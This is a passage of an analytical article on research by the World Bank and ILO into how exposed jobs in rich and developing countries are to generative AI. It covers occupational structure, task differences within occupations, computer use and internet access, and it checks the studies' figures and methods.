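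The public package leaves out the country figures but contains the code for the chart, so anyone who reads the code should be able to see whether the averages use weights. The World Bank could clarify this for other readers by adding a few words to the chart's notes.

### How many jobs the percentages represent

Judging by population alone, developing countries seem to have more jobs exposed to automation, and employment totals allow a closer estimate. The table applies the headline rates to rounded totals of 650 million jobs in rich countries and 2.9 billion in developing ones. It assumes that each rate holds for all the jobs in its group, including those in countries outside the sample.

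| | High-income countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 650 million | 2.9 billion |
| Jobs with automation exposure | 92 million | 131 million |
| Jobs with augmentation exposure | 122 million | 470 million |

On these figures, developing countries have about 40% more jobs exposed to automation than rich countries. At the adjusted rate of 5.7%, they would have about 165 million such jobs.

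The result depends on how countries are weighted. If the 4.5% is a simple average of countries, the true share of jobs could be higher or lower, because it depends mostly on a few very large countries. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Ethiopia have many farmers and could lower it, while China and Brazil could raise it. The true share would have to be below about 3.2% for rich countries to have a larger number of these jobs than developing ones. That is possible, since the share in low-income countries is under 3%, but most workers in developing countries live in middle-income ones.

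The comparison for augmentation is much safer, because developing countries have nearly four times as many jobs that AI could assist. The share of their jobs in this group would have to fall from 16.2% to about 4% before rich countries had more such jobs.

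## Why the gap appears: who works in which occupations

Gmyrek and colleagues explain the gap in automation exposure by occupational structure. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each occupation has the same exposure score in every country.
2. Automation exposure is highest among clerical support workers and, to a lesser extent, professionals.
3. Rich countries have a larger share of their workers in these jobs, while more people in poor countries farm or do other manual work.

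If all three are true, a larger share of jobs in rich countries will be exposed to automation, even if generative AI is no better at any given job there than in developing ones.

Because each occupation has the same score in every country, only differences in occupational structure could produce a gap in the results. The employment data show the gap's direction and size.

### Office workers and farmers

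Clerical work is very common in some rich countries. In Japan, 14.19 million of 67.81 million workers, or 21%, were clerical support workers in 2024, according to *Employment by occupation and sex* (2026), a table from the Japanese labour policy research institute JILPT. The figure is approximate because JILPT converted Japan's own occupational categories to ISCO-08. In low-income countries, all the jobs with any meaningful exposure to generative AI make up only about 15% of employment, according to Gmyrek and colleagues.

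The size of businesses probably explains much of the difference. The World Bank reports that in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than 10 people and more than half work for themselves. Most of these businesses are in agriculture, retail and hospitality. Farmers and stallholders do their own paperwork, while banks and ministries have enough to employ people mainly to do paperwork. The industries with the most work that AI could automate, such as finance, business services and information technology, employ relatively few people in developing countries.

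### The same scores in two countries

Two imaginary countries have the same three groups of occupations, and AI is equally capable in both. A threefold gap can still appear between them if the share of workers in each group differs.

| Occupation group | Jobs in the group with automation exposure | Jobs in the group with augmentation exposure | Share of employment, rich country | Share of employment, poor country |
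|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 45% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Sales, driving and management | 0% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Farming and other manual work | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Only office work contributes to automation exposure:

Rich country: 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5%

Poor country: 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5%

Augmentation exposure comes from both office work and the sales group:

Rich country: (0.30 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.50) = 18%

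Poor country: (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.50) = 16%

The rich country has three times the automation exposure of the poor one but only slightly more augmentation exposure. These inputs are invented and were chosen to give results close to the World Bank's, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. It shows only that occupational structure could be enough to produce the gap.

In the example, the gap also depends on which jobs people take when they leave farming. If 10% of the poor country's workers moved from farms to shops and driving, its augmentation exposure would rise from 16% to 21%, above the rich country's, and its automation exposure would stay at 4.5%. If they moved into offices instead, automation exposure would double to 9%. According to the World Bank, workers in some countries, including Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia, have moved mainly from agriculture into low-productivity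 services such as retail. Export-linked jobs in these countries tend to be ones that AI could assist.

### Why augmentation exposure is nearly equal

Many of the jobs that AI could assist are about as common in poor countries as in rich ones. Gmyrek and colleagues compare Poland with Guinea-Bissau, a low-income country in West Africa. Shop sales assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, while car, taxi and van drivers make up 1.6% and 1.4%. Poland's shares are therefore 1.3 and 1.1 times Guinea-Bissau's, close to the ratio of 1.15 between rich and developing countries for augmentation exposure as a whole.

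Managers, technicians, and service and sales workers account for much of the augmentation exposure across the sample. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, plant and machine operators are also prominent, largely because that group includes drivers. Similar levels of total augmentation exposure can therefore come from quite different jobs.

Rich and poor countries may also differ in how much AI could help workers in exposed jobs. In 16 Latin American and African countries, Gmyrek and colleagues compared the household incomes of people in each exposed occupation with the national median, using household spending for the African countries. The exposed occupations below the median, which include drivers, handicraft workers and sales workers, were all in gradient 1, the exposure level with the lowest average scores. If poor countries have a larger share of their augmentation exposure in gradient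 1 than rich countries do, as seems likely, AI could help with a smaller part of the typical exposed job there.

The share of jobs that AI could augment is nearly equal in rich countries and in developing countries as a group, but it appears to be lower in the poorest ones. In low-income countries, about 15% of jobs are exposed to generative AI in total, and under 3% are exposed to automation. That leaves roughly 12% for augmentation, about two thirds of the figure in rich countries. This estimate is rough because the two inputs come from different samples. Using the ILO's lower estimate of 11% for total exposure would make the augmentation share even smaller.

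### Comparing graduates with graduates

If the gap comes from the kinds of work people do, it should shrink among people who do similar work. Gmyrek and colleagues approximate this comparison by looking at workers with the same level of education. Among college graduates, total exposure is 32.5% in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones. The ratio is 1.2, compared with about 2 for all workers.

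They also report that 13.2% of graduates in low-income countries have automation exposure. On both measures, these graduates closely resemble the whole workforce of a rich country:

| Group of workers | Total exposure | Automation exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All workers in high-income countries | 32.9% | 14.2% |
| College graduates in low-income countries | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| All workers in low-income countries | About 15% | Under 3% |

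Living in a poor country makes little difference to a graduate's measured exposure, so the low national average mostly reflects how few people have graduate jobs. The 4.5% average is therefore of little use for judging the prospects of an accountant in Lomé or Kigali.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The graduate figures come from the smaller sample of 49 countries, which includes only seven that the paper classes as low-income. "Graduates" includes people who began higher education without finishing it. Total exposure combines automation with augmentation, so two groups of graduates with similar totals could differ in automation exposure. And because each occupation has the same score everywhere, the comparison shows that graduates in rich and poor countries have similar job titles, but not that they do similar tasks.

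### Who holds the exposed jobs

Women are more likely than men to have jobs exposed to automation, except in the poorest countries, where few people of either sex have such jobs.

| Income group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 17% | 11% |
| Upper-middle-income | 10% | 6% |
| Low-income | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Clerical work accounts for much of this difference. Based on JILPT's figures, 28% of employed women in Japan were clerical support workers in 2023, compared with 15% of employed men.

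Education and industry could also contribute, so Gmyrek and colleagues fitted a statistical model to survey data on 1.38 million workers. The model, a multinomial logit, estimates how the odds of having automation exposure, rather than little or no exposure, vary with a worker's characteristics. It does the same for augmentation exposure. If a characteristic has the coefficient b, it multiplies the odds by e^b. For women, b is 0.855 for automation and 0.175 for augmentation:

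Automation: e^0.855 ≈ 2.4

Augmentation: e^0.175 ≈ 1.2

A woman's odds of automation exposure are 2.4 times those of a man with the same education, age group, sector, and type of area (urban or rural). Her odds of augmentation exposure are only 1.2 times his. Women and men therefore differ mainly in automation exposure, and education and broad industry don't fully explain that difference.

Education matters even more. Compared with otherwise similar workers who have only secondary schooling, graduates have about three times the odds of automation exposure and 1.6 times the odds of augmentation exposure. This reverses the usual expectation that education protects people from automation, since earlier machines mostly took over routine work, much of it manual. The result follows fairly directly from how the index works, because it scores a bricklayer's tasks close to zero.

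Young workers are more exposed to automation than older ones, particularly in upper-middle-income countries, where 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 are exposed, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. The difference is much smaller in the model, which covers all income groups together. The oldest workers' odds of exposure are only about 20% lower than those of workers aged 16 to 25 with similar characteristics. Much of the raw difference is probably due to younger people's better education and the industries they enter, rather than age itself.

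In rich countries, exposure extends across most of the economy. Total exposure is 41% in financial and business services, 41% in transport and communications (which includes information services), and 32% in commerce. In poorer countries, exposure is more concentrated in a few sectors. Commerce has the largest share of exposed jobs in low-income countries, and most of these are jobs that AI could augment. Agriculture has minimal exposure in every income group.

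Within countries, exposure also tends to rise with household income. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have some exposure to generative AI, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Senegal's richest fifth, much like graduates in low-income countries, is almost as exposed as the average workforce in a rich country. The difference between richer and poorer households is much smaller in Chile, a high-income country, which Gmyrek and colleagues attribute to the two groups having more similar occupations.

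Generative AI could either narrow or widen income inequality. Many occupations exposed to automation pay close to the median, while others, such as computing and business administration, pay well above it. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that automation could narrow income differences by lowering the incomes of some better-off workers, without raising anyone else's. Productivity gains, however, would go disproportionately to households that already earn more. Later changes in wages and prices could alter both effects.

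### Office jobs that may never appear

In today's rich countries, clerical jobs gave many people, especially women, a way into stable employment, and young people often started their careers in them. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that workers in developing countries could miss this opportunity because of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does clerical work before those countries have created many clerical jobs.

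They compare the risk to premature deindustrialisation, in which a developing country's factory employment starts to shrink before reaching the levels richer countries once had. A white-collar bypass could happen without layoffs. A growing insurance company might never hire the thirty claims clerks it would have needed in 1990. Exposure figures would not show this loss, because they count only existing jobs.

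The gap makes developing countries look safe today, but it is also a rough measure of how many office jobs they have yet to create. In the two-country example, the poor country would match the rich one by moving another 20% of its workers into offices, and 9 percentage points of that increase would be jobs exposed to automation. The actual gap is 9.7 points, so if developing countries had the same mix of occupations as rich ones, about that share of their workers would hold exposed jobs in addition to the present 4.5%.

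Even if the argument is right, not all of those jobs would disappear, because AI might do only part of the work in gradient 3. Firms could employ fewer accountants than they would without AI and still employ more than they do now.

The most direct evidence against the bypass would be continued growth in AI-exposed office work as countries get richer. The World Bank reports that between 2012 and 2023, the sectors with the highest AI exposure increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries, while the least exposed sectors lost share. A bypass would produce the opposite pattern, but nearly all of this growth came before firms could use generative AI.

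Industries can contribute substantially to economic growth while employing few people. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance accounted for 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019 but only 2% of jobs. AI could make this pattern more common.

AI might also make office jobs easier to enter. The World Bank suggests that as AI takes on expert tasks, a junior finance officer could become a branch manager sooner, or a policy analyst could do the work of a town planner. Poor countries are short of people with these skills, so cheaper expertise could let banks and local governments expand and hire more staff. This is a serious objection to the bypass, but most of the Bank's examples are skilled occupations, where AI would help someone who already has an office job more than a school-leaver looking for a first one.

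Low wages may also protect clerks from automation, as they protect cashiers whose shops could automate the checkout. They will probably protect clerks less, though, because a firm with computers and an internet connection can often start using a chatbot at little extra cost. The firm would still have to pay for reorganising the work and correcting mistakes.

Developing countries can also create office jobs by serving customers abroad. Business process outsourcing, which includes call centres like Perlah's, employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. The bypass would look less likely if this industry kept adding workers while using AI heavily, but if it shrank, countries hoping to follow the same route would have fewer jobs to compete for. The World Bank considers parts of the Middle East and North Africa especially vulnerable. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have positioned themselves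 as exporters of services, and youth unemployment in some of the region's countries exceeds 25 to 30%.

In one World Bank scenario, low- and middle-income countries move towards the occupational structure of rich countries over 40 years, which assumes that office jobs still appear there. But the Bank also warns that this shift could stall if AI eliminates skilled service jobs faster than it creates them.

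It may take a decade or more to find out. A useful test would compare countries at the same income per person, to see whether those that reach it after 2022 have fewer clerks than those that reached it earlier. Even if they do, generative AI might not be the cause, because computers had already taken over much routine office work. The evidence would be stronger if employment in the most exposed office occupations began to lag behind employment in other office work after 2022, particularly in countries where firms had adopted AI quickly.

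## The same job title, different tasks

Standard exposure measures give accountants in Mali and France the same score, on the assumption that they do the same work. Gmyrek and colleagues test this assumption in the last part of the background paper and reject it. They conclude that these measures "systematically overestimate" the effect of generative AI in developing countries, because workers there do less analytical work even in highly exposed occupations. The headline figures of 4.5% and 16.2% come from a measure of this kind.

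Economists made the same assumption long before ChatGPT, often applying American task descriptions to every country they compared, for example to estimate how many jobs people could do from home. *Global Divergence in the De-routinization of Jobs* (2022) says this could be a problem because countries differ widely in technology, economic structure and workers' skills.

### Asking workers what they do

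Gmyrek and colleagues use two surveys in which workers describe their own jobs. PIAAC, the OECD's adult skills survey, also records how often people do particular tasks at work, and the team uses it for 31 countries, most of them rich. STEP, a World Bank survey of skills in the cities of low- and middle-income countries, adds 15 more, including Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka.

The team averages the answers to 21 PIAAC questions into seven task categories, then combines those into five broader measures that are common in labour economics.

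| Measure | Task categories | What the PIAAC questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | Reading; creative thinking | Reading anything from emails and invoices to professional journals; problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve |
| Non-routine interpersonal | Personal interactions; guiding and coaching | Selling, persuading and negotiating; teaching, advising and planning other people's work |
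| Routine cognitive | Structure and repetition | Planning one's own activities and time (scored in reverse) |
| Routine manual | Controlling machines | Working physically for a long period |
| Non-routine manual | Hands and manual work | Using skill or accuracy with hands or fingers |

Some of the labels overstate what the questions measure. Reading an invoice counts as non-routine analytical work, and the category for controlling machines depends on a question about physical effort.

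Each measure is scaled so that zero is the average for American workers. A score of −0.5 for analytical work means half a US standard deviation less of it than that average.

### Filling the gaps with computer use

The two surveys are hard to combine. PIAAC respondents choose from a scale of frequencies, while most STEP questions allow only yes or no. Many STEP answers are also missing. *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* (Caunedo, Keller and Shin, 2023) reports that answers to the reading questions are missing for 38% of respondents in the average STEP country, 56% in Sri Lanka and 63% in Ghana.

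Caunedo and colleagues get round this with the questions about using a computer at work. Both surveys word these identically and offer the same answers, and fewer than 0.1% of responses are missing. Gmyrek and colleagues adopt the method. For each of the seven task categories, they first estimate a straight line from PIAAC workers:

T = α + βC + ε

Here T is a worker's score in the category, C is computer use, and ε is the part of the score that computer use doesn't explain. They then use the same line to predict each STEP worker's score from that worker's computer use.

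If, for example, α were 1 and β were 0.5 for reading, a STEP worker with a computer-use score of 4 would get a reading score of 3, and one with a score of 0 would get 1. The method ignores how much people read on paper, so a court clerk in Accra who reads paper files all day and never uses a computer would get the same reading score as a bricklayer who doesn't use one either.

In the STEP countries, therefore, all seven scores are measures of computer use, each scaled and shifted by a different amount. Strictly speaking, the finding that workers in Ghana do less analytical work means that they use computers less. Their analytical score is calculated from their computer use, based on the relationship between the two among PIAAC workers.

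Caunedo and colleagues checked this shortcut in several ways. The predicted scores correlated strongly with scores built from STEP workers' own answers, except for manual work. Letting the line differ between occupations, or change with a country's income, made little difference to the results. The most reassuring check used a subset of 28 countries, 26 of which are in PIAAC and need no prediction. In that subset, analytical work rises with national income about as steeply as in the full sample of 42. The shortcut is therefore unlikely to have created the overall pattern, though it could easily misplace an individual STEP country.

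### Less analytical work under the same title

The most detailed comparison uses 4-digit occupations, which PIAAC provides for seven countries: Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Workers in occupations with higher exposure scores use computers more and do less physical work, which suggests that the ILO–NASK index ranks occupations sensibly. The seven countries look broadly similar, although Chileans do more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. But the paper classes all seven as high-income, so comparing them can't show how a clerk's work differs between rich and poor countries.

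Gmyrek and colleagues make that comparison using 2-digit occupational groups in all 46 countries. Within the same exposure class, workers in high-income countries generally use computers more, do more analytical and interpersonal work, and do less physical work. Analytical work increases from gradient 1 to gradient 3 in rich countries, while in middle-income countries it starts lower and stays fairly flat. None of the STEP countries is on the paper's list of low-income countries, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about Mali or Ethiopia.

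Caunedo and colleagues find that when one country's income per person is 2.7 times another's (one unit on a logarithmic scale), its workers typically do 0.46 standard deviations more analytical work. About 0.28 of this comes from people doing more of it within the same occupation, and 0.19 from more people working in analytical occupations. Different tasks under the same title account for about 60% of the relationship. The gap is widest among managers, professionals and technicians. Occupations rank almost the same by analytical work in poor and rich countries, with a correlation above 0.95. Managers do more of it than labourers everywhere, but managers in poor countries do less than managers in rich ones.

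Caunedo and colleagues use broad 1-digit occupation groups, so "the same occupation" is a loose description. "Managers" can mean the heads of large companies in one country and people running small hotels in another. Some of what they attribute to different tasks could come from a different mix of jobs within each group. The 2-digit groups in the background paper reduce this problem but don't remove it.

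### Turning tasks back into exposure

Gmyrek and colleagues next ask what each country's exposure would be if it depended on the tasks people report. They fit this model to occupational groups across all 46 countries:

E = f₁(CU) + f₂(RM) + f₃(NRA) + f₄(NRI) + ε

E is the group's original exposure score. The other letters stand for computer use, routine manual, non-routine analytical and non-routine interpersonal work. Each f is a smooth curve, so the effect of more computer use, for example, can level off. The team uses the fitted curves to predict a new score for every occupational group in every country, then averages the scores, weighted by employment.

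The adjusted national scores follow income much more closely than the original scores do. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise.

The model has to learn this indirectly, because the original score E is the same for a given detailed occupation everywhere. The data therefore contain no example of a job becoming less exposed because its tasks were different. The curves mostly reflect that office workers use computers more than builders and also score higher. The team then uses this contrast between occupations to estimate differences within an occupation. A manager in Laos who seldom uses a computer gets a score closer to those of other jobs with little computer use. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has scored the tasks such managers do.

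Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka are STEP countries, where the analytical, interpersonal and manual scores are calculated from computer use. Their adjusted exposure therefore depends on computer use alone, even though the model appears to have four inputs.

### A second estimate by another route

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, reach a similar conclusion with a different exposure measure. They start from Felten, Raj and Seamans's 2021 American index, which links ten AI capabilities, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities. Using data on American workers, they estimate how 35 of those abilities relate to answers to 18 PIAAC questions. They can then calculate an exposure score for any worker who answered comparable questions. When averaged by occupation in the United States, these scores have a correlation of 0.91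 with the original index.

They have survey data for 53 countries from PIAAC, STEP and a survey of Chinese cities, and they predict exposure in another 55 from characteristics such as income, internet use and university enrolment. For the STEP countries, they use workers' answers about a range of tasks instead of inferring everything from computer use. This makes their study a partly independent check on the background paper, although the two rely on many of the same interviews.

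If each occupation gets the same exposure score in every country, average exposure in the least developed countries in the study is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the American level. If the scores instead reflect the tasks workers do in each country, the gap grows to 0.8. After this adjustment, high-income countries have 26% of employment but 59% of the most exposed quarter of the world's workers. More than half of workers in rich countries are in that quarter, compared with about one in ten in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

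Lewandowski and colleagues attribute 78% of the variation between countries to differences in tasks within occupations and 31% to occupational structure, with an overlap of −9%. Their introduction gives 22% for occupational structure, which is the sum of the 31% and the overlap. These shares aren't very stable. *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), a version of the study from seven months earlier, put the contribution of tasks at about 47%. In both versions, adjusting for tasks widens the gap, and that finding deserves more trust than either percentage.

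The 78% is compatible with the explanation that the headline gap comes from how many people farm and how many work in offices, because Lewandowski and colleagues leave out skilled farm workers in every country to match STEP's urban sample. Caunedo and colleagues exclude agriculture too, and Gmyrek and colleagues drop skilled farm workers from their task analysis. All three studies remove what is probably the largest difference in occupational structure between rich and poor countries. Their results show that tasks matter a great deal among people who work outside farming, but can't show that tasks matter more than occupations for the whole workforce.

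### Old surveys and the role of computers

Workers answered the STEP questions between 2012 and 2016, whereas the newest PIAAC data are from 2022 and 2023. Gmyrek and colleagues use the latest PIAAC round for each country, so they sometimes compare a rich country's recent jobs with a poorer country's jobs of a decade earlier. Jobs can change noticeably in that time. Lewandowski and colleagues found that exposure rose in 12 of 13 high-income countries between the early 2010s and the early 2020s, mostly because tasks changed within occupations. Their own comparison is less affected, since most of their PIAAC data are about as old as STEP.

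Newer evidence suggests the difference in computer use remains large. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. On average, only about three in ten of their workers used a computer every day. Lewandowski and colleagues give figures of 75% for the United States and 58% for China. The questions aren't identical, but the 2026 survey leaves out informal businesses, which probably use computers even less.

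STEP covers only cities, which probably biases the result in the other direction. An office worker in a capital is more likely to have a computer than one in a small town, so a survey of the whole country would probably show an even wider gap.

The heavy reliance on computer use is a more serious objection. In the regressions by Lewandowski and colleagues, the share of workers using computers in each sector explains 24% to 45% of the variation in exposure between countries, more than any other factor in most versions. Part of this link is built in, because three of the 18 questions behind their exposure score are about email, spreadsheets and programming. But the difference in computer use between the United States and China is associated with only 15% of the difference in their exposure.

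It is also debatable whether a job without a computer is less exposed. Generative AI could largely do the work of a clerk who keeps accounts in a paper ledger if the firm typed in the numbers. The original index measures what is technically feasible, and by that standard the clerk is exposed. A lower score for using a paper ledger would instead reflect how soon the firm could use the technology. Computer use can be a misleading guide even to that, since the World Bank found that 21% of Nigerian firms that mainly keep handwritten records use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on mobile phones.

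The adjustment therefore mixes two kinds of difference. Solving fewer long problems and doing more physical work are differences in the work itself, which should lower exposure. Doing the same paperwork by hand is a difference in equipment, which could disappear within a few years. Lewandowski and colleagues' results suggest that the work itself does differ, but neither study cleanly separates the two.

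### What happens to the 14.2% and the 4.5%

There is no adjusted version of the headline figures because Gmyrek and colleagues did not reclassify occupations using the adjusted scores. They explain that these scores are averages, while the index needs both an average and a spread to place an occupation in a gradient. They suggest that researchers reclassify occupations in studies of single countries with better data on local tasks.

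Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) also object to fixed scores. Their country-specific measure in *Global Automation Atlas* distinguishes automation that replaces labour from automation that assists it. A revised headline would need this distinction, which Lewandowski and colleagues don't make. But Garg and colleagues use their own classification, so their results can't directly replace the World Bank's percentages.

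For total exposure, the direction of the correction is fairly clear. The true gap is probably wider than the one between 32.9% and 20.7%.

The effect on automation exposure is harder to predict. Accountants and other professionals would probably score lower in developing countries, and even a small drop would take accountants below the cutoff for the automation class. But clerks account for much of the automation exposure, and Lewandowski and colleagues find that clerical workers have the highest exposure of any major group at every income level. Clerks who do less analytical work might even be easier to replace. In the seven countries with detailed data, analytical and interpersonal work is most common around gradients 2 and 3 and less common in gradient 4, where many jobs consist of following set procedures.

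The similar levels of augmentation exposure in rich and developing countries, 18.7% against 16.2%, look less secure. Managers and technicians make up much of this group, and their tasks differ most between rich and poor countries. If a fifth of these jobs in developing countries had too few exposed tasks to qualify, the 16.2% would fall to 13%, and rich countries would have 1.4 times the augmentation exposure instead of 1.15. Some jobs would also move from automation into augmentation. If one percentage point did so, augmentation exposure would rise back to 14%, while automation exposure would fall from 4.5% to 3.5%. Both assumptions, the fifth and the one point, are only illustrations, since nobody has estimated either.

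Even when a job stays in the same gradient, AI may be able to help with less of it. A manager who spends most of the day supervising people on a shop floor will gain less from a tool that drafts reports than a manager who writes reports every week. This weakens Gill's claim that developing economies have more to gain from AI, at least for the jobs people already have.

Exposure scores, adjusted or not, could still miss some gains from AI. If managers do little analysis because they never learned how or can't afford an analyst, a cheap AI tool might let them do more.

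## Internet access and who could benefit

The 16.2% figure for augmentation exposure in developing countries describes a potential benefit and includes workers who have never been online. The benefit available today is smaller, because workers need a device, a connection and enough skill to use the technology productively. In the background paper, Gmyrek and colleagues measure part of this gap by separating exposed workers with internet access from those without it.

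The researchers also find that most workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are online, even in poor countries. They conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption from generative AI before the gains. There is strong evidence that many workers can't yet use AI, but much less evidence that disruption will come first.

### Dividing exposed jobs by internet access

The analysis uses the smaller sample of 49 countries, which have 43% of the world's employment. In 32 surveys, people reported whether they had internet access. The Latin American and West African surveys ask about the household's connection, while the PIAAC skills survey asks individuals how they use phones, tablets and computers outside work. To make the answers comparable, the team tried several PIAAC measures on Chile, which has both kinds of survey, and kept the one closest to the household figure. The two figures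 are 97.2% and 97.4%. This is a weak test because almost any sensible measure would give a high figure where nearly everyone is online, but the other PIAAC countries are mostly rich and well connected too.

For the remaining 18 countries, the team predicts access with a logit model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that a worker has internet access. Some of the x's describe the worker (sex, age, education, occupation and industry). Others describe the country, including its income per person and the shares of people with electricity and internet access. The model also includes interactions between some of these variables, so education can matter more for one age group than another.

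With so many variables, a model can end up fitting accidents in the data. The team therefore uses a method called lasso, which chooses the coefficients that minimise:

prediction error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|)

The second term penalises large coefficients, which shrinks the unhelpful ones, many of them to zero. The team sets the penalty's strength, λ, by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

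To test the model, the team counted workers as online if their predicted probability of being online was above 66%, then compared the result with what people had reported. The model was right 83% of the time. The estimates for the 18 countries use the probabilities themselves instead of this threshold, so a taxi driver with a 40% probability of being online adds 0.4 of a job to the online group and 0.6 to the offline group.

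The 83% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of people were actually online. If 80% were, a model that predicted access for everybody would be right 80% of the time. Accuracy matters because the 18 countries include India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, so internet access is predicted for most of the sample's workers in developing countries.

### From potential to usable benefit

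Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that people without internet access hold 66.9 million (15.1%) of the 441.8 million jobs with augmentation exposure in their sample.

The total of 441.8 million looks too large for 49 countries. They have about 1.5 billion workers, so the total would be 29% of their workforce, whereas the paper's global figure for augmentation exposure is about 17%. The total would fit the larger sample of 135 countries better. The 15.1% is probably more reliable than either count, because a scaling error would affect both counts in the same way.

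Nearly all exposed workers in rich countries are online, so the offline share in developing countries must be higher than the overall 15.1%. Excluding rich countries' jobs raises it to roughly a fifth, whichever sample the total refers to. AI could augment 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, but if a fifth of those are out of reach for now, the share that could benefit falls to about 13%. The share in rich countries would then be 1.4 times as high, instead of 1.15 times.

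The loss is far greater in the poorest countries. Shop assistants and drivers are almost as common in Guinea-Bissau as in Poland, but very few of those in Guinea-Bissau are online.

| | Poland | Guinea-Bissau |
|---|---|---|
| Shop assistants, share of employment | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Shop assistants with internet access | Nearly all | 4.3% |
| Online shop assistants, share of employment | About 6.7% | 0.2% |
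| Car, taxi and van drivers, share of employment | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Drivers with internet access | All | 7.8% |
| Online drivers, share of employment | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Poland's share of online shop assistants is about 30 times Guinea-Bissau's.

In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI and 10% of the people in them have internet access, so only 1.2% of workers are both exposed and online. Gmyrek and colleagues report that 26% of workers in the richest fifth of Malian households have augmentation exposure and that "only 22 percent" have the internet access they need. The 22% fits the national figure only if it is a share of the exposed workers, rather than of all workers in that fifth. In that case, 5.7% of workers in the richest fifth are both exposed and online, which is about 1.1% of all workers. If so, almost everyone in Mali who could use AI in an exposed job belongs to the richest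 fifth.

The surveys for Mali and Guinea-Bissau date from 2021, and internet access can spread quickly. In Peru, the share of people online rose from 40% to 74% between 2015 and 2022. The figures for the two African countries are therefore probably too low for 2026, though not by enough to bring either close to Poland's level.

### Are the workers facing automation better connected?

In low-income countries, about 13% of college graduates have jobs exposed to automation, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues infer that the first job losses could fall on skilled, connected people who hold some of the better jobs in their countries.

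Graduates are more likely to be online than other workers, whatever their job, so comparing this 72% with the 10% in Mali would exaggerate the contrast. A fairer comparison would be with graduates in the same countries whose jobs AI could assist.

Mali's figures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that workers facing automation are mostly online. The 1.2% of workers who are exposed and online includes those with automation exposure. If 2% of Malian workers had automation exposure and 72% of them were online, they alone would make up 1.4% of the workforce, more than the 1.2% total. So either very few people in Mali have these jobs, or many of those who do are offline.

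Gmyrek and colleagues describe the pattern as "small buffer, big bottlenecks" in their introduction but "no buffer, big bottlenecks" in their conclusion. The first fits the numbers better, since 28% of the exposed graduates are offline. In finance and business services, one of the most exposed sectors everywhere, nearly a third of exposed workers in low-income countries are also offline.

But whether workers have internet at home probably doesn't affect their risk of being replaced. An insurance company can replace a claims clerk with software as long as the company itself is online. Perlah's job in the Philippines likewise depends on decisions by her employer and an American bank. To measure exposure to automation, the survey would need to cover companies' internet access rather than workers'. This makes the buffer even smaller than the data suggest, which supports the paper's conclusion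 but weakens its evidence.

### The earlier study of Latin America

Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024) first made this argument in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean. They asked whether poor access to digital technology would protect workers from automation or keep them from the benefits of AI. Their exposure shares are not comparable with the World Bank's because they used the ILO's older 2023 index, which sorts occupations into "automation potential", "augmentation potential" and an intermediate class called "the big unknown".

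The test was whether people used a computer at work. PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, had data on this for four Latin American countries. In Mexico and Peru, jobs that generative AI could augment made up about 14% of employment, and roughly three fifths of those jobs were done without a computer. In New Zealand the share was also about 14%, but only a sixth of those jobs were done without a computer.

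The team then fitted a logit model to 112,112 PIAAC respondents and used it to predict computer use in 16 Latin American countries. It estimated that 44% of women's jobs with augmentation potential and 50% of men's, about 17 million jobs in total, did not involve a computer. In many of the countries, more than half of teachers had augmentation potential and a computer at work, but in Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua, most had augmentation potential but no computer at work.

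Most jobs with automation potential already involved a computer. Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua were again the exceptions, where around half of these jobs were predicted not to involve one. Gmyrek and colleagues suggested that the lack of computers might protect workers in poorer countries temporarily, and that the pattern probably extended to poor countries elsewhere. In the background paper, two of the same researchers find much less protection.

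The change in measure could explain part of that difference. A clerk who keeps paper files at work but has a smartphone at home would count as protected in the Latin American study and as connected in the background paper. Neither paper establishes how many such clerks there are.

### Home internet as a guide to AI at work

Estimates of who could benefit from AI also depend on how access is measured. About half of the jobs AI could assist in Latin America could not benefit when the test was computer use at work. The share is 15% when the test is internet access, in a sample that includes far poorer countries. The two studies use different indexes and years, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because many people with internet access at home don't use a computer in their job.

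In the Latin American study, Gmyrek and colleagues replaced predicted computer use at work with whether the household owned a computer. This changed the share of jobs counted as digital, but the share was still higher in richer countries than in poorer ones. Household measures therefore seem good enough for ranking countries but poor at showing how many workers could use AI in their jobs.

Data on home internet access can overstate or understate how many people could use the internet for their work. A shop assistant with a phone may have no reason, or no permission, to use it for stocktaking, while a bank clerk with no connection at home may have one at the office. In most low-income countries, overstatement is probably the larger error because few workplaces have computers.

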